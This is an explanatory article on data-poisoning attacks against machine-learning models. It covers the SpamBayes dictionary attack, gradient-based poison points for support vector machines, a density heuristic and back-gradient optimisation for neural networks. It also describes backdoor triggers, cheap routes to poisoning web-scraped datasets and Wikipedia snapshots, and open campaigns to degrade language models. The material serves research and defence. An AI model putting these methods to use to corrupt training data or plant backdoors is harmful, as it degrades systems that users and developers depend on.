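# Availability attacks by data poisoning: degrading machine-learning models with gradient-based and generative methods

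## Availability and integrity attacks through training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker damages a machine-learning model by putting harmful examples into its training data. An availability attack, also called indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning, causes the model to make more mistakes across ordinary inputs, in the worst case so many that it becomes unusable. An integrity attack causes the model to fail only where the attacker has chosen, for instance by classifying one malicious file as harmless, while it otherwise works normally. Security researchers first studied poisoning attacks on worm detectors and spam filters, and later on image classifiers and language models.

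### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how little it took to ruin SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from mail that already carries a label, either spam or "ham", the trade's word for legitimate mail. It splits each message into tokens (words and word-like strings) and gives every token w a score:

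score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain w. A word scores 1 if it has appeared only in spam and 0 if it has appeared only in ham. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value and combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. It labels the message ham if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

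The attacker emails the victim a dictionary. The victim correctly labels the message as spam, so the filter counts every word in it as a word that occurs in spam. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages has a spam score of 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary emails to the spam messages raises that score to 0.68. The same thing happens to nearly every other word that a colleague or a bank might write.

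Nelson and colleagues used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built on Enron email. Their most effective practical version of the attack used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup postings. It did more harm than a version using an English dictionary of 98,568 words, because real email contains slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacks. With 101 attack emails in the training mail, 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of ham.

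The 1% figure counts messages, which makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it is, because the attack emails are enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack emails, 2% of the total, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. Anyone who looked at message sizes would notice the attack.

A spam filter is meant to save time, but once it misfiles a third of legitimate mail, the user has to search the other folders for it and reads the spam along the way. Checking messages labeled "unsure" takes time too. The user then gains nothing from the filter and disables it, so the spammer's advertisements reach the inbox without the attacker having to disguise them.

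The same paper proposes a defence that trains a small filter with and without each incoming email, tests both versions on a few dozen messages whose labels are known, and rejects any email that makes the filter markedly worse. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against a second attack by the same researchers, in which the emails contain only words likely to appear in one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the target's classification 60% of the time. Because the attack affects a message that has not arrived yet, testing the filter on old mail may not reveal it.

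### The attacker's problem, stated as an optimisation

SpamBayes trains by counting words, but most of the models that researchers have attacked since then train by minimising a loss. Such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. It is near zero when the model gives the right labels with confidence, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Training searches for parameters that make the loss on the training examples small, usually by using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The training program computes the gradient, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

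A model can fit its training examples well and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold back a validation set of examples that the model never trains on, and use it to estimate how well the model will do in use. A poison point is a training example that an attacker has made or altered.

With these terms the attack has an exact statement. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give a form that also covers the earlier gradient-based attacks on two-class models. Write T for the clean training data, P for the poison points, V for a clean validation set and w for the parameters:

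choose P to maximise: validation loss L(V, ŵ)

where ŵ minimises: training loss on T and P together

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another one inside it. In the inner line, the victim trains honestly on whatever data have arrived, and in the outer line, the attacker chooses the data knowing that the victim will do so. The poison P affects the validation loss only through ŵ, the parameters that the victim ends up with. To evaluate a candidate set of poison points, the attacker therefore has to train a model on it, and trial and error soon becomes impractical when each guess requires a training run. This motivates the use of the poisoning gradient, the derivative of the trained model's error on clean data with respect to a poison point. Computing it requires differentiating through the victim's training.

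The problem is easy to solve for the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues pose it in much the same way, as choosing the attack email that maximises the expected spam score of the next legitimate message, given that the filter will train on that email. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Adding a word therefore never hurts the attacker, so the best attack email contains every word. This shortcut is not available in most other models, because every parameter depends on all the training examples at once.

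An integrity attack leaves the inner line alone, because the victim trains in exactly the same way. Only the outer objective changes:

choose P to minimise: loss L(V′, ŵ)

V′ contains the same inputs as V, but the attacker chooses the labels. In a handwritten-digit task, if the attacker relabels one person's 8s as 3s and leaves every other label true, a model with low loss on V′ misreads that person's 8s but otherwise works normally. The true labels matter as much to the attacker as the false ones because they preserve the model's normal performance. If the attacker relabels all the digits, the same formula gives an availability attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that an attack with chosen labels may violate integrity or availability, depending on which misclassifications the attacker wants.

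### Three axes, and the NIST definitions

They accordingly describe an attacker's goal along three separate axes.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes, which can be a loss of integrity, availability or privacy. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts information about the system, its users or its data. Attack specificity describes which samples the attack affects. A targeted attack affects a particular set, such as those of one user or service, while an indiscriminate attack affects any user's or service's samples. Error specificity describes which mistakes the attacker wants. An error-generic attack can cause any wrong answer, while an error-specific attack must make the model mistake one class for another particular class, such as an 8 for a 3.

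The third axis was new in 2017. It is meaningful only with three or more classes, because a filter that labels messages as either spam or legitimate can misclassify a given message in only one way.

The meanings of "availability" and "integrity" have shifted over the years. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues used "availability" for false positives, legitimate mail that the filter blocks, and "integrity" for false negatives, spam that the filter lets through. Their attack on a single bid therefore counted as a targeted availability attack, although all the victim's other mail may arrive as usual. By the later criterion, which is whether the system still operates normally, it looks much more like an integrity attack. "Targeted" is also ambiguous. Here it describes an attack on a particular message, but some authors use it for attacks that force a specific wrong answer. Muñoz-González and colleagues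 added their third axis partly to distinguish the two meanings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to settle the terms. Its taxonomy, published in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services. It defines an integrity violation as forcing the system to perform badly at its intended purpose and to produce predictions that suit the attacker. The third category is again privacy compromise.

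The definition of availability also covers energy-latency attacks, which use queries to a trained model and don't alter its training data. A poisoned classifier usually answers as promptly as before, but it fails the "reliable" half of the definition because users can no longer depend on its answers. The NIST taxonomy's description of availability poisoning is closer to the spam case, as it refers to indiscriminate degradation of the entire model that in effect prevents its use.

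Among integrity attacks, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few selected samples, from backdoor poisoning. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Some attacks don't fit neatly into this scheme. For example, a language model that outputs gibberish only after a trigger phrase has a backdoor, but the effect is a loss of availability.

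### What the victim sees on a clean test set

Testing a poisoned model on clean data should reveal an availability attack but not a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares the two attacks on two collections of small greyscale images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Khan and Abusaqer used 8,000 training images and 2,000 clean test images from each collection. On each they trained three standard classifiers: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

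Their availability attack was label flipping, in which they picked images at random and replaced each true label with a random wrong one, leaving the images unchanged. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They measured the attack success rate, the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to class 0 once the square was added. The poisoning fractions were 5%, 10% and 20% of the training set. Because the attacks altered existing images and added none, these percentages are the same for the clean set and the total.

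At 20% the results, in per cent, were these:

| Data and model | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
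| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100.00 |

On the digits, label flipping lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by seven points. The backdoor lowered it by only a quarter of a point, but worked on almost every image that carried the square. The backdoor was also effective at 5% poisoning, or 400 images, instead of 20%, with a success rate between 96.67% and 100% in all six combinations of data and model.

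With a fifth of its training labels wrong, the random forest lost at most three quarters of a percentage point of test accuracy, about as much as it lost to the backdoor. A developer who looked only at test accuracy could hardly have told the two attacks apart, though the wrong labels also did little harm. The backdoor had a larger effect on the linear SVM, lowering its accuracy on the clothing images by 3.3 points. These are small experiments with simple models and one fixed random seed, and some of the differences may be noise. For example, the linear SVM did slightly worse on the clothing images with 10% of its labels flipped than with 20%.

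Still, random label flipping looks like a weak way to make a model useless. It reduced accuracy by at most seven percentage points with 1,600 poisoned samples, whereas the dictionary attack made the filter lose more than a third of legitimate mail with 1% of the training messages. The comparison is loose, because the systems differ and the dictionary emails were so long, but it is consistent with Vassilev and colleagues' remark that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to work as an availability attack. Label flipping is the natural baseline because it requires no knowledge of the model and very little computation. A method that carefully computes its poisoned samples is worth the extra work only if it does more damage at the same poisoning fraction.

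The NIST taxonomy concludes that defenders can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy. This requires a test set that the attacker has not touched and an earlier result for comparison. It also reveals the poisoning only after the developer has paid for the training run, and the developer still has to find the poisoned data.

### What the attacker knows and controls

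Every result in this field depends on assumptions about the attacker, which vary widely between papers. Muñoz-González and colleagues list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features used to represent inputs, the learning algorithm with its loss function, and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four. Assuming perfect knowledge is seldom realistic, but it gives an upper bound on the damage to expect.

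An attacker with limited knowledge uses substitutes. If the training data are secret, the attacker collects similar data and computes the poison on those. If the data are public but the algorithm is unknown, the attacker trains a surrogate model and hopes that the poison also works on the victim's model. A surrogate also helps an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm when the bilevel problem for that algorithm is too hard to solve. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, but calls this generally unrealistic and suggests that a surrogate set from the same distribution could replace them.

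NIST's terms for the same range are white-box (full knowledge), black-box (little or none) and gray-box (anything between). Vassilev and colleagues classify the SpamBayes attack as white-box, meaning the attacker knows the training data and the model. That assumption seems too strong for the dictionary version. The attack's designers understood how SpamBayes computes its scores, but the attacker who sends the emails needs to know nothing about the victim's mail except its language.

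Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. Some can only add points. A spammer, for example, can send new mail but cannot edit what is already in the victim's archive. Others can alter existing examples, as Khan and Abusaqer did. In the extreme case, an attacker slightly alters the whole training set, which is how unlearnable examples work. Adding points enlarges the dataset, so a poisoning fraction means little without its denominator. If an attacker adds 2,500 points to 10,000 clean ones, the poisoned points equal 25% of the clean set but 20% of the total.

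Control over labels matters at least as much. An attacker who flips labels has this control by definition. PDFRate, an online service that looked for malware in PDF files, let users confirm or reject its verdicts, so a malicious user could give it false labels. More often, the attacker does not choose the label. When people submit programs to a malware database, for example, antivirus engines label them. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Nelson and colleagues assumed a version of this restriction in which the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email was labeled as spam in training. They suspected that an attacker who could get emails labeled as ham (legitimate mail) would be even more dangerous.

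A backdoor attack requires someone to put the trigger into an input after the model is in use, whereas an availability attack requires no further action from the attacker once training has begun.

### Routes into web-scraped data

These attacks all assume that the poison reaches the training set. For a spam filter this is easy, since anyone can send an email. For models trained on large parts of the web, it had long been unclear whether an attacker could do this, until *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways.

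The first, split-view poisoning, exploits how large image datasets are distributed. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, is a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire after the list is compiled, and whoever buys one can serve any picture at the old address, under the old caption. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

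The second method, frontrunning, applies to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment rarely ends up in training data. But developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot program processes articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the live page. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way. They call the estimate conservative, but it ignores edit limits and bans, which in practice would keep an attacker well below that figure.

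The paper does not test whether these shares are large enough for an availability attack. The authors tested an integrity attack on a private copy of the data. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. It is much less clear whether such small fractions could degrade a model's general performance, and the authors note that modern networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise. The Wikipedia figure is higher, but Wikipedia is often a small part of the training data. It makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a well-known collection of text for language models, so 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would come to roughly 0.1% of that collection.

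Maintainers have since partly addressed this weakness. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed since the list was made. But this check can reject many images. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint, apparently mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. For Wikipedia, the proposed defenses are to snapshot articles in random order or to add a waiting period in which trusted moderators' corrections can still reach the snapshot.

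### Documented cases

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains for poisoning. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In the 2018 collection, they found one match on visual similarity, a domain whose new owner served advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

Vassilev and colleagues list three poisoning incidents outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious mail through. In the third incident, somebody submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files for payment) through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify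 that family. The Gmail and VirusTotal cases are integrity attacks, because the attackers wanted particular errors. Tay comes closest to a loss of availability because the service went offline, although Microsoft chose to withdraw it while it could still converse. All three systems kept learning from new input after their release, as SpamBayes did.

There has been at least one open attempt at an availability attack on language models in general since January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to a practically endless supply of faulty code, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers say, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." It is not known how many sites have joined or whether the companies filter the material out. A Reddit group with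 the same general purpose had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The one success the article reports is an AI-written search summary that falsely said Donald Trump had died of rabies. This single planted error may not have involved training at all, since such summaries can draw directly on current web pages. Neither case shows that poisoned training data made a model generally worse.

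## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

The dictionary attack needed no optimisation, because the best attack email contains every word. The best poison point for a support vector machine is not so obvious. In the 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson (who had also worked on the SpamBayes attack) and Pavel Laskov computed the poisoning gradient and used it to move a poison point by gradient ascent.

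### How a support vector machine uses its training data

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, which carry the labels +1 and −1. The linear version gives each input x a score:

f(x) = w · x + b

A linear support vector machine computes a score by multiplying each feature of the input (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) by a weight, then adding the products and a constant b. It assigns the input to class +1 if the score is positive and to class −1 if it is negative. The inputs that score zero form the boundary between the classes.

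Many boundaries may separate the same training data. The SVM picks the one with the widest margin, a strip along the boundary where scores lie between −1 and +1 and where, ideally, no training examples fall. Real data usually put some examples inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, and each of these incurs a hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

Here y is the example's label. An example on the correct side of the boundary and outside the strip has no penalty. For any other example, the penalty grows with its distance from that region. The developer chooses a constant C, which sets how much weight these penalties have relative to the width of the margin.

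The trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where every αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Examples outside the strip on the correct side have α = 0, so the developer could delete them without changing the model. Examples on the edge of the strip have an α between the limits, and those inside it or on the wrong side have α = C.

A poison point has no effect if it lies outside the margin on the side of its false label. Because α cannot exceed C, a poison point's direct contribution to the weights is at most C times its feature values, so an attacker who can use larger values can do more damage.

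### Moving one mislabelled point

The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label, for instance a picture of a 7 with the label "1". So far this is ordinary label flipping. The label then stays fixed while the attacker changes the picture:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data plus the poison point.
2. Compute the gradient of the hinge loss on a clean validation set with respect to each feature of the poison point.
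3. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
4. Repeat until the validation loss stops rising noticeably.

The attacker uses gradient ascent to increase the hinge loss instead of the error rate, because the error rate changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary and is flat otherwise. In a two-dimensional test, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found that the hinge loss approximated the error rate well.

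With a linear SVM, the validation loss keeps growing as the poison point moves away from the training data, so the attacker has to limit how far the point can go. In the two-dimensional test, which had 25 training points per class, the researchers confined the poison point to a square, and it ended up in a corner. The starting position also matters, because if the point begins too close to the class whose label it bears, its α may drop to zero, which makes the gradient vanish.

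The method also works on SVMs with curved boundaries. These compare examples through a kernel, a function that measures similarity as if the data lay in a space with more dimensions. The 2012 attack computes the input itself, while earlier attacks on such models produced a point in the higher-dimensional space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn back into an email or an image.

### One image among a hundred

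Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 features with values between 0 and 1. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images, used another 500 for validation, and measured the error on MNIST's separate test images.

In the 2012 paper's runs, a single poison image, equal to 1% of the clean set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with the mislabelled image already in the training data, so the lower figures show the error with one flipped label, and the increase came from altering the image. The alterations straightened the bottom stroke of the 7, so that it looked more like a 1, and added a ring of noise to the 4 that made it resemble a 0.

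These runs are individual examples rather than averages. The researchers also repeated the experiment on fresh random samples, adding more poison points one after another. The error rose steadily with the share of poison points but varied considerably between runs. They attribute this variation to the small samples.

One image can have a lot of influence in a training set of 100, and results on larger sets are more mixed. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise earlier evaluations for using very small datasets, among other things. They tested four leading attacks newer than the 2012 one against linear SVMs. The attacker had full knowledge, the victim had no defence, and the poison equalled 3% of the clean set. The best attack added less than four percentage points of error on the digit pairs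 1 and 7, and 6 and 9. It added about nine points on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures, and more than thirty on Enron email.

The striking effect on digits in 2012 was probably due in large part to the tiny training set, but the email result shows that a linear SVM can be very vulnerable to poisoning on other data. Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. For idealised classes with bell-shaped distributions, they prove that a linear model can withstand even the best possible attack if the classes are far apart and vary little, and if the attacker can choose poison only from a small region.

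The attack works only if the attacker can set the poison point's label and build a real object with the computed features. Building one is trivial for images, whose features are their pixels, but the 2012 paper leaves it as an open problem for email and similar data.

### Deriving the poisoning gradient

Step 2 takes the most work, because the attacker has to know how the trained model would change if the poison point were slightly different. The attacker could find this out by changing each of the 784 pixels in turn and retraining, but one update to the point would then require 784 training runs. With calculus, the attacker can work out the answer after a single run.

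Write c for the features of the poison point, J(w, c) for the training loss on the clean data and the poison point together, and L(w) for the validation loss. The vector w now holds all the parameters, including b, and ŵ is the value of w that minimises J. The validation loss depends on c only through ŵ, so the chain rule gives:

poisoning gradient = (dŵ/dc)ᵀ g

The vector g is the gradient of L with respect to the parameters, and the superscript T means that the matrix is transposed, so its rows and columns are exchanged. Computing g is easy, but dŵ/dc, the change in the trained parameters per change in the poison point, is difficult to compute because training finds ŵ by searching, and there is usually no formula for ŵ to differentiate.

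But the attacker does know that the search ended at a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero:

∇J(ŵ, c) = 0

(The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters.) If c moves slightly and the victim retrains, the equation holds again at the new minimum. The left side therefore does not change as c moves. Its change has two parts, one that comes directly from c and one that comes from the shift in ŵ, and they must cancel:

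M + H (dŵ/dc) = 0

dŵ/dc = −H⁻¹ M

Putting this into the first formula gives the result:

poisoning gradient = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ g

This method, implicit differentiation, finds the derivative of ŵ from an equation that ŵ satisfies.

- g tells the attacker which changes in the parameters would raise the validation loss, and how fast.
- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters. It measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In a steep, narrow valley the same push shifts the minimum less than in a flat one, which is why the formula contains the inverse of H.
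- M measures how much each feature of the poison point changes the training gradient of each parameter. If the point has no influence on training, M is zero and so is the poisoning gradient.

The hinge loss has a kink where it reaches zero, which complicates the derivation for an SVM, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked with the α values instead. Examples on the edge of the strip have a score of exactly +1 or −1, and they must keep that score when the poison point moves slightly. This condition gives a system of linear equations for the changes in α and b, with about as many unknowns as there are examples on the edge. The solution is valid only while no example moves from one group to another, such as from the edge to the inside of the strip. The attacker therefore takes many tiny steps and updates the SVM after each one from the previous solution, which takes less computation than training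 from scratch.

In the general form, H requires the most computation. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³, as Muñoz-González and colleagues point out. Doubling the number of parameters therefore makes the inversion take eight times as long. A linear classifier for MNIST digits has 785 parameters, so H has about 616,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries. The attacker has to repeat the calculation at every step and for every poison point.

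The attacker can avoid inverting H by solving H v = g for the vector v with conjugate gradients, a method that improves a guess step by step and needs only products of H with other vectors. The difference between two nearby training gradients approximates such a product, so the attacker never has to compute H itself. The poisoning gradient is then −Mᵀ v.

This shortcut saves time and memory, but it assumes that the training gradient is zero. If the attacker's training run stops before it reaches the minimum, the formula may give the wrong direction. The method therefore suits convex models, where every point with zero gradient is a minimum of the training loss and a standard solver can get very close to one. Training a neural network that precisely usually takes too much computation, so later attacks differentiate through the individual training steps instead.

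### The calculation for a model with one parameter

Suppose the model is a single number w, and training minimises the sum of ½(w − x)² over the training points x. The best w is then the average of these points. Nine clean points between 0 and 4 add up to 18, so the clean model is w = 2. The validation loss is ½(w − 2)², which is zero for the clean model.

The attacker adds one poison point c. The training gradient is now the sum of w − x over all ten points, or 10w − 18 − c, and setting it to zero gives:

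w = (18 + c)/10

In this example, the formula for the trained model gives dw/dc = 0.1 directly. The general method gives the same answer. H, the derivative of the training gradient with respect to w, is 10, and M, its derivative with respect to c, is −1, so dw/dc = −M/H = −(−1)/10 = 0.1.

The validation gradient g is w − 2, or (c − 2)/10, and the poisoning gradient is:

0.1 × (c − 2)/10 = (c − 2)/100

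The gradient is positive when c is above 2 and negative when c is below 2. Suppose c can take any value from 0 to 10. An attacker who starts at c = 3 moves up until c reaches 10, with the gradient growing along the way. The model is then w = 2.8 and the validation loss is 0.32. An attacker who starts at c = 1 moves down to 0, where w = 1.8 and the loss is 0.02. Both attackers follow the gradient correctly, but the first does sixteen times as much damage. An attacker who started at c = 2 would never move, because the gradient there is zero.

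Gradient ascent starting from c = 1 cannot reach the better solution, because it would have to pass through c = 2, where the loss is lowest, and it never moves toward lower loss. An attacker can reduce the risk of missing the better solution by trying several starting points.

The allowed range of c matters just as much. Without an upper limit on c, the loss would grow indefinitely, as it does for the linear SVM. If the victim discarded every point outside the range of the clean data, 0 to 4, the attacker could raise the loss to at most 0.02, whatever the starting point. Filters against poisoning rely on this effect.

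### Other convex models

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) extended the derivation to a broad class of convex learners and worked it out for SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. The attacker chooses a target model and looks for the smallest change to the training data that produces it. In one experiment, the attacker tried to hide a warming trend in a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen. When the attacker minimized the total change to the figures, the solution altered a single year. This is closer to an integrity attack, but it uses the same derivative of the trained model.

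In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) used the method for an availability attack on malware detection in PDF files. They attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which are linear models that differ in how they penalise large weights. LASSO's penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the model in effect selects features. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. The researchers capped each count at 20, because an attacker who could add any number of keywords would have unlimited influence. Counts are also whole numbers, so the attacker cannot follow the gradient exactly. For such cases, the researchers propose changing one feature at a time, choosing among those with the largest gradients.

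The experiment used 300 clean training files and up to 75 poison points, or 20% of the combined set. With all 75 added, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of the other two models rose slightly less. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less harm. The attack worked about as well when the attacker computed the poison on a separate sample of 300 files, so knowing the victim's training data, a strong assumption of the 2012 attack, made little difference here.

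Poisoning disrupted feature selection before it raised the error rate. With less than 5% poisoned data, LASSO's selected features overlapped with its original selection hardly more than a random choice would have. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression was more robust because it spreads its weights over more features.

### A heuristic without the bilevel problem

In both the SVM and the PDF experiments, a computed poison point did more damage than a flipped label. This does not show that the attacker needs the poisoning gradient, because methods that take less computation may also beat random flipping. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that such methods exist for attacking linear classifiers. Biggio was also the first author of the 2012 attack.

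Their heuristic places a mislabelled point where the other class is densest. To poison a classifier of 4s and 0s, for example, the attacker looks for the most typical 4 possible and labels it "0". The attacker estimates how typical a candidate c is from its distances to the available examples x of the 4s:

density(c) = average of exp(−‖c − x‖² / h)

The constant h is the average distance between two examples of the class. Each example contributes a value near 1 if it is close to c and near 0 if it is far away. The attacker then improves c by gradient ascent on this density, which involves no model and therefore no retraining. The attacker also does not need the victim's training data, since a separate sample of the same kind is enough.

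A second trick makes the search smaller. The attacker mixes a few randomly chosen examples of the class and adjusts only their proportions, rather than every pixel. For MNIST, 15 examples were enough, so the attacker optimises 15 numbers instead of 784. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the best number of examples was 30.

It is surprising that the heuristic works, because it puts its point far from the solution of the bilevel problem. In a two-dimensional illustration in the same paper, that solution lies far out in a corner, as in the 2012 experiments, while the heuristic's point is in the middle of a class. The heuristic's point does damage because its label is false. In the one-number model, which has no labels, a poison point in the middle of the data would leave w almost unchanged.

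Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with random label flipping and with gradient attacks on SVMs and logistic regression. For each pair of MNIST digits they used 400 training images, and for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes 300. They report that the heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when C was large, that is, when the model was freer to fit individual training examples. The average times to compute enough poison for 20% of the total (100 points for MNIST, 75 for CIFAR-10) were as follows, with C = 1:

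| Data and model | Gradient attack (seconds) | Density heuristic (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4 against 0, SVM | 123 | 11 |
| MNIST 4 against 0, logistic regression | 261 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 frog against ship, SVM | 116 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 frog against ship, logistic regression | 16,851 | 9 |

The time saved on the digits hardly matters, because few attackers would mind waiting two minutes. In the last row, however, the gradient attack took more than four and a half hours to poison a classifier that had only 300 clean training images, while the heuristic took nine seconds. The heuristic also requires less knowledge of the victim, so attackers seem to have little reason to use the gradient attack on such a model, except perhaps to avoid detection.

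The heuristic's poison points can be detected because they cluster: a mixture of typical examples is close to the average of their class, so all the points end up near the same spot. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, built four defences around this pattern. ("Beta Poisoning" is the heuristic's name, after the symbol for the mixing proportions.) One defence flags training examples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is suspiciously small. Another uses a threshold on the distance to the class averages, since a poison point is labelled as one class but lies near the average of the other. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both flagged every poison point and no clean example. However, the researchers designed these defences for this one attack, and an attacker who knew about them could try to spread the points out,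 though this would probably make the attack less damaging.

Cinà and colleagues tested the heuristic only on linear classifiers, so the case against the bilevel problem is also limited to those models. A linear model has one straight boundary, so it cannot separate a cluster of false 0s from the 4s that surround it, and the cluster shifts the boundary for all other images too. A neural network can bend its boundary around such a cluster and may still classify most of the surrounding 4s correctly.

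## Back-gradient optimisation: extending the attack to neural networks

The formula for the poisoning gradient, −Mᵀ H⁻¹ g, holds only once training has reached a minimum, which seldom happens with a neural network. A neural network passes each input through layers of units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. This allows decision boundaries of almost any shape, but the training loss then has many minima instead of one, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them.

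The size of H is another obstacle. The largest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked in 2017 has more than 450,000 parameters, so H would have over 200 billion entries. Conjugate gradients avoid this problem, but the formula also fails if the loss is flat in some direction, because H then has no inverse.

In their method, back-gradient optimisation, the attacker trains the model for a fixed number of steps, T, and calculates how a small change in the poison point would have altered the result. Training does not have to reach a minimum. The rest of the attack works as it did in 2012. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, an earlier attack on a deep network computed poison only for the last layer and treated the others as fixed. Their attack takes every layer into account.

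### Differentiating the training steps

A single training step changes the parameters as follows:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇J(w(t), c)

Here η is the step size, c is the poison point and J is the training loss. If c moves slightly, w(t+1) changes for two reasons. The poison point enters the training gradient directly, and it has also influenced the earlier steps, so w(t) is different too. With H and M defined as before, but computed at w(t), the two effects add up to:

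dw(t+1)/dc = (I − ηH) dw(t)/dc − ηM

I is the identity matrix. The starting parameters do not depend on c, so the derivative starts at zero. Each training step then updates it by this rule, so the attacker never has to invert H.

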